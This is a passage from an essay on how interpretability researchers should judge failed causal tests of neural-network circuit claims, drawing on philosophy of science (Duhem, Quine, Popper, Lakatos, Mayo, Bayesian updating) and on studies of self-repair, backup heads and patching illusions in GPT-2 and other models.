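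Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. At least one code is also questionable. They record no falsifiability test for the IOI paper, although Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test that bears directly on the first assumption in the list, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version. The code makes sense only if a test has to be presented as a test of a stated assumption to count, which would be a stricter standard than most readers would infer from "no falsifiability test".

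In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and neither found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but it is weak evidence because the coders had only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Abstracts seldom mention which sections a paper contains, so the count would probably have been close to zero even if many of the papers had such a section. The result does show that the assumptions are missing from the part of a paper that most people read. The coders also disagreed on 43% of the papers about whether the abstract disclosed any assumptions, often because only one of them counted an informal remark about limitations.

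### How often papers hedge

The problem measured in these audits is mostly overstatement. Annotators noted an explicit hedge in the paper for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. However, they noted hedges only as a by-product of the coding and did not search for them systematically, and Joshi and colleagues say that many papers use strong language in the abstract and hedge in the body.

In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) measured hedging across machine learning as a whole by counting words such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four leading conferences. The rate fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1.45 afterwards. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed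 at about 9.3 per 1,000. Jang and colleagues suspect that AI writing tools remove expressions of doubt, but the timing alone can't establish that.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found a similar downturn in hedging across 403,247 abstracts of AI preprints, but an increase in medical preprints. They warn that word lists count expressions without capturing how those expressions function in context. For example, "may" can express doubt about a result or describe what a model can do.

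Neither count gives a separate figure for interpretability papers. Jang and colleagues' list also covers only words about certainty, so an abstract could say that a head "contributes to", "is involved in" and "plays a role in" a behaviour and still score zero.

The causal ladder misses these phrases for a different reason. The codebook lists "influences" as a marker for the second rung, so if a researcher ablates a head, sees some change and writes that the head "influences" the output, the wording matches the method and the gap is zero. But without test settings or a minimum effect, that sentence rules out almost nothing. Researchers could reduce the measured rate of overstatement to zero by replacing every "computes" with "influences", but this would make their claims harder to refute.

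### A strong headline with a weaker fallback

Overstatement should make claims easier to refute. "This is the only circuit for the task" is false if someone finds a second one. But if a weaker version of the claim goes by the same name, people can repeat the strong version until a test refutes it, then defend the weak version and say that the hypothesis still holds. The strong version implies the weak one, so any evidence for the strong version also supports the weak one, but a result that refutes the strong version may not refute the weak one.

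A single paper can describe the same result in both stronger and weaker terms. Joshi and colleagues describe an anonymous paper that located factual knowledge in a network by changing activations and editing weights. The paper says in some places that certain components "store" facts, and in others that they mediate the model's factual predictions. If a later team changed the same fact just as easily by editing a different component, that would count against the claim that the first component stores the fact, but not against the claim that it mediates the prediction.

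In their paper on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues keep the "might" of their hypothesis in the abstract but drop it in the heading of the main section, which introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning". Just below that heading, they write that there is a strong case for *some role* in all models, and that "majority" becomes harder to establish as models grow. If ablating induction heads reduced in-context learning only slightly, the result would therefore count against "majority" but support "some role".

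Olsson and colleagues graded the claims "contributes some" and "contributes majority" separately, so anyone who falls back on the first after the second fails a test is visibly defending a different claim. The distinction is easier to lose in later work that cites "the induction head hypothesis" without specifying which version.

Defenders of a claim can also fall back on a broader meaning of a noun. Olsson and colleagues admit that their previous paper was "a bit vague" about what an induction head is, so they define it by its copying behaviour on repeated random tokens. This lets other researchers identify the heads without accepting any theory about them. But the hypothesis also covers circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" that match patterns only approximately. If removing every head that met the definition had little effect, someone could still claim that other heads had a similar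 enough mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues set no limit on how similar it must be.

Moving to a weaker claim is ordinary scientific correction when the researcher says that the stronger one has failed. Joshi and colleagues' scores can't show how often researchers say so, because a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract gets the same score whether or not its discussion acknowledges that other circuits may exist.

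## When a causal test fails, what may reasonably be blamed?

A researcher whose prediction fails can blame the test instead of weakening the claim's wording. Sometimes this is right, because code has bugs and an ablation can disturb a network in unintended ways. But researchers can make some excuse of this kind after every failure, so readers need a way to tell which ones to accept.

### What a failed prediction refutes

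Call the circuit story H and the auxiliary assumptions A1, A2 and so on up to An. The story does not imply any particular measurement by itself. It does so only together with the auxiliaries:

if H and A1 and A2 and … and An are all true, the test gives result O

If the test gives some other result, at least one of those statements is false:

not O, therefore not (H and A1 and A2 and … and An)

Deduction stops there. To get from this to "H is false", the researcher must already know that every auxiliary is true.

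For the name movers, H might be that the three heads are mostly responsible for the model predicting the right name, and O that the logit difference falls by at least half when all three are ablated. It fell by only 5%, but whether that makes H false depends on at least six auxiliary assumptions.

| Auxiliary | What it assumes in this test | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The replacement averages remove the heads' information about the name and do nothing else | The averages disturb later components |
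| Metric | The logit difference measures the behaviour that the story is about | The ablation mainly helps some third word |
| Prompts | The model uses the claimed mechanism on these sentences | The templates allow a shortcut |
| Choice of components | These three heads are the only ones doing this job | A fourth head does it too |
| Code | The program changed the intended activations | It changed them at the wrong word |
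| No compensation | All other components behave as they did before | Other heads take over |

Here the last assumption was false, but usually nobody knows which one failed. The assumptions also can't all be listed, because the list would always have to include the catch-all "nothing else interfered."

Anyone who treats the 5% as a refutation of H also assumes that everything in the table is correct. Pierre Duhem, the French physicist who gave the problem its classic statement, made the same point about physics. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) quotes his observation that a physicist who blames one proposition implicitly accepts all the others, and that the conclusion is only as sound as the physicist's confidence in them. A successful test relies on such assumptions too. If the logit difference had fallen by 60%, the cause might have been a bug that damaged the entire layer.

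### Duhem's claim and Quine's wider one

Duhem and Quine held different views on what is now called the Duhem–Quine problem. Duhem's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, is a nineteenth-century experiment on light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the rival wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault compared the two speeds, and physicists took his result to show that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this refuted the whole group of propositions from which Newton and his successors had derived the speeds, but not the particle hypothesis on its own. The group included assumptions about how water and air act on the particles, and any of those could have been wrong.

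Duhem meant this as a claim about physics. His reason, as Ariew (1984) explains in *The Duhem Thesis*, was that physicists seldom observe the quantity a hypothesis is about. To measure a coil's electrical resistance, for example, they need instruments, which they can trust only by relying on more physics. Duhem accepted that sciences with more direct observations could test their principles one at a time.

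Circuit research seems to fall in between. Researchers can read any activation exactly, so claiming that a head put 0.59 of its attention on the right name requires very little theory. Claiming that the head supplies most of the answer requires everything in the table. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the seat of an illness from symptoms across the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and inspect it. Interpretability researchers can sometimes work like the watchmaker. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a single head's weights to see whether it came out again, compensation by other heads could not have affected the result. Their ablation of the three name movers was more like the doctor's work, because the rest of the network was running and could react.

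Half a century after Duhem, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended the problem to all knowledge. He described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, and held that we can keep any statement "come what may" if we change enough of the others. If someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street saw none, they could decide they were wrong about what brick looks like or which street they were on. As a last resort, they could decide they were hallucinating.

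Ariew separates two claims often combined as the Duhem-Quine thesis. The first is that a failed prediction does not show which statement is false. The second is that we can always save a statement we favor by adjusting something else. Duhem held at most a limited form of the first. Quine seemed to assert both in 1951, but later wrote in a letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial".

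The second claim is the one that would make every circuit story safe for ever, and it has a serious flaw. Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, pointed out that logic does not guarantee a usable replacement for the auxiliary that a defender gives up. Let O′ be what the test actually showed. To save H properly, the defender needs some revised set of auxiliaries R such that

if H and R are true, the test gives O′

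and R must not be a trick, such as changing what the words mean. Whether such an R exists has to be shown case by case. Grünbaum aimed this at Duhem, though Ariew argues that it hits only Quine, because Duhem never promised that a rescue would succeed.

Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* distinguishes deleting an auxiliary from replacing it. A defender can always make H compatible with an awkward result by deleting an auxiliary, but this achieves very little. "Something must have been wrong with the ablation" removes the contradiction between the name mover story and the 5% fall, but gives no reason to expect 5% instead of 50%. A defender who says that particular backup heads took over the job supplies a replacement auxiliary, which implies a small fall.

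Dropping an auxiliary assumption probably also weakens other results that depend on it. Suppose someone defends the name movers by arguing that replacing activations with averages gives no reliable information about this network. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to obtain the circuit's 87% faithfulness score, so the defender has to give up that score too. Laudan objects more generally that people who invoke the Duhem–Quine problem treat every logically possible response to a failure as reasonable. Discarding most of the evidence for the circuit is logically possible but not very reasonable.

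The Stanford Encyclopedia entry defends Quine against Laudan's appeal to shared principles of good reasoning. In Quine's picture, those principles are also part of the web of belief, so people could revise them. That is a fair reply about the foundations of knowledge, but it gives little help to a researcher defending a circuit claim, who presumably does not want to abandon the principles that made the original experiments count as evidence.

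### Excuses that predict something new

When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it.

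Both excuses were legitimate because each gave astronomers something to look for. Popper turned this into a rule, which Maher quotes in *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*: a new auxiliary is acceptable only if it "does not diminish the degree of falsifiability or testability" of the system, but increases it. In Maher's restatement, a researcher may blame an auxiliary only by replacing it with one that leads to new testable predictions. Popper needed a rule like this because he rejected inductive reasoning. If we could establish that the auxiliaries were true, a failed prediction would refute the theory by deduction, but establishing them requires induction.

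By this standard, "these particular later heads compensated" is a good excuse because it makes testable predictions. Those heads should favour the right name more strongly after the ablation than before, and ablating them along with the name movers should do far more damage than ablating the name movers alone. Saying only that "the network must have compensated somehow" is a bad excuse, since that would fit any disappointing result.

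The rule limits which excuses people may propose, but a permitted excuse can still be false, as with Vulcan. Maher objects that the rule may lead scientists to count a true theory as falsified. This could happen whenever an auxiliary was at fault but nobody had yet worked out what to replace it with.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, tried to repair this by judging a whole series of theories over time, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they may change when predictions fail. He judged a programme by how this belt changes. PhilPapers' *research programs* page distinguishes theoretical progress, where the programme makes predictions,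 from empirical progress, where observations confirm them. A programme degenerates when its changes only account for failures that have already happened.

Suppose a model is said to choose between "is" and "are" using a few heads that find the subject of the sentence and pass on whether it is plural. This explanation works for statements but fails for questions. One research team proposes that a second group of heads finds the subject when it follows the verb. It predicts that ablating this group will impair the model's choice in questions but not in statements, and confirms this, which makes the change progressive. Another team says that questions were never part of the claim. When the explanation then fails on sentences with two nouns, the team excludes those too, and eventually the explanation covers little beyond the prompts that first suggested it. Each exclusion might be reasonable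 on its own, so the problem is visible only when you consider them together.

Lakatos's test is not a complete solution either. Mayo notes that Lakatos conceded that people can defend any hard core progressively, because with enough ingenuity they can always find a modification that yields a successful new prediction. Both he and Paul Feyerabend suspected that the difference between successful and unsuccessful theories owed a lot to the talent and resources of their supporters. This is troubling in a field where one well-staffed laboratory can run many more follow-up experiments than its critics.

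### Patience with young theories

If scientists dropped every theory at its first failure, few theories would survive long enough to become good. Lakatos thought that any worthwhile research programme develops amid results that seem to contradict it. The auxiliary assumptions around a new idea are usually new too, so nobody has had time to find their faults. Often there is also no better theory to move to. If astronomers had abandoned Newton's theory because of Uranus's orbit, they would have had no replacement and would have given up the calculation that led to Neptune. Gershman (2019) makes a similar point about ad hoc auxiliaries, which people invent to rescue a theory. Inventing them can lead to discoveries, as it did with Neptune, though psychologists often see the habit as a flaw in human reasoning.

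Duhem described two scientists facing the same failure. A timid one protects the fundamental hypotheses by adding corrections and sources of error, while a bold one changes the fundamentals. Both responses are logically acceptable if they end up agreeing with experiment. Duhem thought that "good sense" would eventually show that the bold scientist had been too hasty or the timid one too stubborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this helps much, and the planetary cases support that doubt. Good sense would presumably have led astronomers to posit Vulcan, which does not exist, because positing an unseen planet had recently explained the orbit of Uranus.

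This is a decent reason to keep working on a circuit explanation after a failed test, but a much weaker reason to rely on it, for example in arguing that a model is safe. A research team can, and perhaps should, keep investigating an idea in which it has 30% confidence, but it ought to tell everyone else how confident it is.

Patience also makes more sense for a general research programme than for a claim about one network. It may take years of better methods before anyone can fairly judge the idea that networks contain separable circuits. A claim about three heads in GPT-2 small does not need that long, because the model is small and public, its behaviour on a given prompt is repeatable, and researchers can check most of the suspected auxiliary assumptions.

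### Probing the blamed error separately

Popper and Lakatos judge an excuse by what it adds to the theory. Mayo asks more directly for evidence that the blamed error occurred. On this view, a researcher who blames an instrument's mirror for a failed test should examine the mirror for the fault.

Not all of the 1919 eclipse observations agreed with Einstein's prediction about starlight. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, argued that a distorted mirror had spoiled the conflicting result. Supporters of Newton were suspicious, and Eddington's enthusiasm made them more so. In Mayo's account, a detailed analysis of the data implicated the mirror and settled the matter for most people. The participants' opinions of Einstein explained how hard they scrutinised each other's arguments, but nobody treated those opinions as evidence about the mirror.

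Mayo also distinguishes between having evidence that an auxiliary assumption failed and merely not having ruled that out, a difference that excuses tend to blur. If the failure merely hasn't been ruled out, the test is inconclusive, because it neither refutes the circuit claim nor shows that the auxiliary was at fault. To rule out an error, Mayo requires the auxiliary to have passed a severe test, roughly one that would very probably have exposed the error if it had been there.

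Suppose a researcher says that an ablation failed because the code altered the wrong position. They can run the same code on a small network built by hand, where the position that matters is known. If the ablation works there, the excuse becomes doubtful, whether or not the claim about name movers is true. If it fails there too, the original result is not evidence for or against that claim until someone fixes the bug.

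Other auxiliary assumptions are harder to isolate. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Mayo cites, suggested that experimenters escape Duhem's problem because they understand their instruments far better than their subject matter. That is plausible for telescopes, and in circuit research it is true of the code. But an ablation works by sending altered numbers through the network being studied, which nobody understands yet, so knowledge of the instrument is hard to separate from knowledge of the subject. This is probably the main reason disputes over ablations last longer than disputes over bugs.

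*Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem* criticises Mayo's proposal, holding that no one has a well-developed solution to Duhem's problem and that much of Mayo's wider programme depends on this one. Another worry is regress, since the test of the mirror has auxiliaries of its own. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) replies on Popper's behalf that scientists can test auxiliaries too and be guided by how well they have held up. The regress also matters less if the second test relies on different assumptions from the first, because a defender who wants to reject both results then needs two separate excuses to be true.

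### The same reasoning in numbers

Bayesian philosophers assign blame by giving probabilities to the hypothesis being tested and to the auxiliary assumptions, then updating them after the test fails. The standard example comes from Jon Dorling, and Mayo sets out the calculation in full. Newton's theory T, together with the auxiliary assumption A that tidal friction is too weak to matter, gave the wrong value for a slow acceleration of the moon. Dorling supposed that a scientist of the time gave T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and thought the observed value was 50 times as likely if A was false as it was if A was true and T false. The update lowers T only from 0.9 to 0.897 but lowers A from 0.6 to 0.003, so nearly all the blame falls on the assumption about tidal friction.

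In an invented example, let H be a circuit story with a prior probability (before the test) of 0.7. Let A be the assumption, independent of H, that the test works as intended, with a prior of 0.9. H fails the test if ablating the circuit lowers the metric by less than half. The probability of this result is 0.05 if H and A are both true, 0.8 if A is true but H is false, and 0.6 if A is false, whether or not H is true.

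| Situation | Prior | Chance of failure | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |
| H false, A true | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.2160 |
| H true, A false | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.0420 |
| H false, A false | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.0180 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3075 |

Bayes's theorem says that each situation's new probability is its share of the total in the last column. Adding the two rows where H is true, and then the two where A is true, gives

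H after a failure = (0.0315 + 0.0420) / 0.3075 ≈ 0.24

A after a failure = (0.0315 + 0.2160) / 0.3075 ≈ 0.80

So confidence in the story, H, drops from 0.7 to 0.24, while confidence in the test drops only from 0.9 to 0.80. The failure is substantial evidence against H even though nobody has proved that the test was sound.

We can change one number at a time. If the story is vague, the chance of a smaller fall when both H and A are true might be 0.4 instead of 0.05, because "these heads contribute" does not predict a fall of more than half. If the story stays precise but the method is doubtful, the probability of A might start at 0.5.

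| Case | H after failure (from 0.70) | A after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Precise story, trusted method | 0.24 | 0.80 (from 0.90) |
| Vague story, trusted method | 0.56 | 0.89 (from 0.90) |
| Precise story, doubtful method | 0.52 | 0.31 (from 0.50) |
| Vague story, doubtful method | 0.63 | 0.46 (from 0.50) |

Vague wording and a doubtful method both protect a story in this calculation, but in different ways. When the method is doubtful, the failure can be blamed on it, and A falls from 0.50 to 0.31. When the story is vague, the result is not very surprising to begin with, so there is little need to blame the method. In the last row both protections apply, and the failed test lowers A by about 7 percentage points, compared with 46 for a precise story tested with a trusted method.

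A vague story also gains almost as much as a precise one when the test succeeds. If the metric falls by more than half, the same arithmetic raises the probability of the precise story from 0.70 to 0.90 and that of the vague one to 0.86. In principle, the vague story is still at a disadvantage, since its overall chance of failing is higher (0.53 against 0.31). But this matters only if its supporters count those failures as failures, and vague wording makes that easy to avoid.

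The philosopher Michael Strevens isolates the part of the blame that comes only from learning that H and A are not both true. With the original priors, ruling out that both are true leaves a probability of 0.37, with 0.07 of it from cases where only H is true and 0.27 from cases where only A is true. Dividing each by 0.37 lowers H to 0.19 and A to 0.73. The statement that was more probable at the start loses less, which matches how most people would assign blame.

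It also exposes the weak point of the Bayesian approach, the choice of priors. Mayo observes that scientists who swapped the numbers Dorling gave T and A would reach the opposite conclusion from the same observation. In the circuit example, a firm believer who starts with H at 0.95 ends at 0.72 after the failure, and their confidence in the test drops from 0.90 to 0.57. A sceptic who starts with H at 0.3 ends at about 0.05 and thinks the test was fine. The two agreed about the method beforehand and now disagree about it only because they started with different opinions of H. Mayo objects that what people think of Einstein should have no bearing on whether a mirror was warped.

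Mayo is right that the calculation can't determine which assumption to blame. John Earman, a philosopher more sympathetic to Bayesian methods, agrees that they do not solve Duhem's problem, but still finds them an illuminating way to represent it. That seems about right for circuits too. The numbers help show which assumption the conclusion depends on and how useful a separate check would be. Suppose that, after the failure in the first table, someone tests A independently and establishes that the method worked. The probability of H then falls from 0.24 to 0.13. If they establish instead that the method was broken, it returns to 0.70, because a broken test was equally likely to fail whether or not H was true. Even the firm believer's probability for H falls from 0.72 to 0.54 if the method is shown to have worked.

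### Three questions for any excuse

A reader who meets an excuse for a failed test can ask:

1. Did the researcher state it before the test?
2. Does it predict something new?
3. Did anyone check that prediction, and what did they find?

The first question matters because even one simple ablation depends on six kinds of auxiliary assumption, each of which can fail in several ways. A researcher who waits until the test has failed will always find an assumption to blame. Naming the likely failures beforehand removes most of that freedom, provided that the warning is specific. A warning that "other components may compensate", without specifying which ones or by how much, would excuse almost any result.

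An excuse first offered after a test fails can still be a good one. Nobody had proposed an eighth planet before Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, but Neptune was accepted because the idea did well on the other two questions. Vulcan did as well as Neptune on the first two questions and failed on the third. In the IOI case, "other heads compensated" is worth taking seriously mainly because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads, so anyone who doubts the excuse can ablate those heads too and measure how much of the logit difference remains.

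## When can the intervention be blamed?

Ablating all three name mover heads reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, which Wang and colleagues attributed to other heads compensating. Several groups have since tested that explanation, in GPT-2 and elsewhere. Researchers also blame ablations for pushing a network into states that no real text produces. Patching can even make a false explanation of a circuit pass its test. Since 2025, some circuit explanations have come from a substitute network, so their defenders can also blame a failed test on the substitute.

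### Other components compensate

Wang and colleagues searched for heads that began to affect the output directly after they removed the name movers, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the undisturbed network, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two tend to copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the network compensates because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the rest learns to work without them. If dropout is necessary for compensation, a network trained without it should not compensate.

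McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a network trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of a single attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer changed. Often a later attention layer raised the logit more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the guess that dropout causes compensation. It shows that compensation can occur without dropout, but dropout could still be part of the reason for it in GPT-2.

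Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right token's logit, ignoring anything later components do in response. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

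If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it was incomplete and very irregular. For the same head, it varied from one token to the next, and sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so the model did better without the head.

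Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repair, but some heads in the last layer were also repaired, even though only a normalisation step (LayerNorm) follows them. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the remaining scores larger. On average, this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they describe as a rough guide.

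They traced another part to small sets of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's job.

#### Freezing the backups

If researchers ablate the name movers and hold the backup heads at their normal outputs, the backups cannot compensate, and the logit difference should fall.

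Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, the logit difference was 2.57 normally and 2.29 without the name movers. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by a further 0.57. Those heads therefore do compensate, but about 1.72 of the original 2.57 remained. Either the name movers mattered less than their direct effect suggests, or something else was also compensating for them.

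Gong and colleagues also looked for backups without using the published list. They scored every other head by how much more it mattered once the name movers were gone:

growth = size of the head's ablation effect without the name movers − size of its effect in the intact network

When the name movers were ablated, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. To test whether the backups would react to any damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how far they shifted the output. When one of these sets was ablated instead, a documented backup outranked another head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

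The evidence is much weaker outside IOI. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve further cases, which covered several kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Anyone explaining away a null result for a different head therefore can't rely on the IOI findings and will have to run the test again on that head.

#### When the excuse explains everything

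The definition of self-repair makes the excuse easy to abuse, because self-repair is whatever is left over. Take the head that directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit:

| Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| +0.1 | 0.6 |

Every result corresponds to some amount of self-repair, so the term alone rules out none of them. (Rushing and Nanda call the first row "downstream breakage", where later components do worse because of the ablation.)

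An irrelevant head would also give a null result. Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements, made on one head at a time in the intact network, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. A defender could therefore call any inert head a backup for some failure that nobody has yet caused. To make this claim testable, the defender has to name the components whose loss would activate the head.

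The excuse is also more plausible for some heads than others. Rushing and Nanda anecdotally report the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads do not get repaired. If that holds up, a null result for an induction head should count more heavily against the claim about it than a null result for a name mover.

#### Do the backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components, which they call counterweights, oppose an earlier one all the time. In their account, an ablation only releases that opposition and doesn't switch anything on.

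Their main experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They then turned that signal down in steps, from its normal strength (a dose of 1), through none (0), to the full signal for the opposite verdict (−1). At each step they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal gets weak enough, then jump. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

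contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A negative slope here means that the component helps more as the earlier signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. On the IOI task, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

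This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a backup head that takes over gradually would also have a negative slope. Gong and colleagues did find that the backups contributed gradually more as they removed more name movers. They measured the backups' combined direct effect in favour of the right name at 0.57 before any ablation and 1.68 after it. Neither "dormant" nor "opposing" seems quite right for these heads as a group. However, Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects, not direct ones, so the two papers may disagree less than their wording suggests.

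*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer just before it had written. This happened on ordinary text, with no ablation. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer's output in such a model would presumably also remove the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. But the pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups.

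### Activations that no text produces

Some ablation results make no sense if ablation only removes information. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, Rushing and Nanda set the output of a last-layer head to zero. The right token's logit sometimes rose even when the head had been pushing it up, which, taken at face value, would mean that the head both supported and harmed the same prediction.

They blamed the choice to replace the head's output with zeros. Only the normalisation step could respond to this head, and zeroing its output can shrink the residual stream enough that normalisation inflates everything that remains. If that is what happened, gentler replacements should shrink the stream less often. For another head in the same layer, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the stream shrank 100% of the time with zeros, 98.75% with the head's average output and 90.66%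 with its output on unrelated text. This order fits the explanation, but even the gentlest replacement usually shrank the stream.

Rushing and Nanda conclude more generally that an ablation may create a set of activations that no input could produce. The network was never trained on such states, so its behaviour in them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. They recommend not setting activations to zero, holding the normalisation fixed, or altering only the path from one component to another.

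The trouble with this excuse is that it applies to almost every ablation, including the successful ones. The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score was measured with the output of every attention head outside the circuit replaced by an average, and no sentence is likely to put GPT-2 small in that state.

One answer is to measure how unnatural each ablation was. Ahmad and colleagues' dose provides a way to do this for a single component when prompts come in matched pairs, such as a true statement and its false counterpart:

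dose = 2 × (m − v) / d

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and d is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false one, so m is 4 and d is −2. Leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of 1, and setting it to 3 gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −4, so an ablation meant to delete the signal instead reverses it and makes it four times as strong.

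Replacing an activation with an average can also go wrong. If the two activations are 4.1 and 3.9 and the average over all statements is 4.5, replacing the true statement's activation with that average gives a dose of 5, which makes the signal five times stronger. The dose is near zero on average over a balanced set of prompts, but Ahmad and colleagues show that it can be far from zero for individual pairs, especially when the two activations are close together.

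Their straight lines hold only between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond a full reversal. A researcher who blames unnatural activations can therefore report the dose. If it was −4, the explanation is worth considering, and repeating the test at 0 should give a different result. If the dose was already close to 0, an extreme dose can't explain the result. The combination of activations could still have been unnatural, since the dose describes one component at a time.

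Ahmad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that part of a patch's measured effect on the IOI task comes from interactions between components. The study also found that this part grows as the patch moves the activation farther, which is another reason to report the distance.

Gong and colleagues checked whether the backup heads were an artefact of this sort by repeating their search with the normalisation held at its usual values. If rescaling had caused the backups' growth, that growth should have vanished. Instead, the backups kept about 80% of it and stood out from other heads more clearly than before.

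### Patching that works through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the predicted result for the wrong reason. The dispute over this is about subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation (a list of numbers) from one run into another. Researchers often suspect that one direction in the activation, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers, stands for a particular piece of information. They patch along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. If the output changes as predicted, they conclude that the network uses the direction to carry the information.

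Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this conclusion can be false. As a small example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The value of a depends on the information of interest, but nothing later in the network uses it. The value of b affects the output, but it is 0 on every normal input, so that pathway is dormant.

| | a | b |
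|---|---|---|
| Run being patched | −1 | 0 |
| Run supplying the patch | 1 | 0 |
| After patching a alone | 1 | 0 |
| After patching along a + b | 0 | 1 |

Patching a alone correctly leaves the output unchanged, because the network doesn't use a. Patching along the diagonal direction a + b raises the sum from −1 to 1 by adding 1 to each number. This sets b to 1, a value it has in neither run, and the output changes. The researcher sees the predicted effect and attributes it to a direction that the network never uses in that way.

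Makelov and colleagues argued that this happens in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The MLP at layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used optimization to find a direction in its activations that changed which name the model chose when patched. But patching the MLP's whole activation had very little effect, which is odd if one direction inside it carries the answer. They attributed the direction's effect to the part of it that nothing downstream can read. If so, removing that part should make the patch stop working, whereas removing it should make no difference if the network really used the direction. When they removed it, most of the effect disappeared. The same test left the effect of a direction in the residual stream largely intact, so it does not reject every direction.

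In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their search, rather than to a fault in subspace patching in general. They add that the examples have helped the field.

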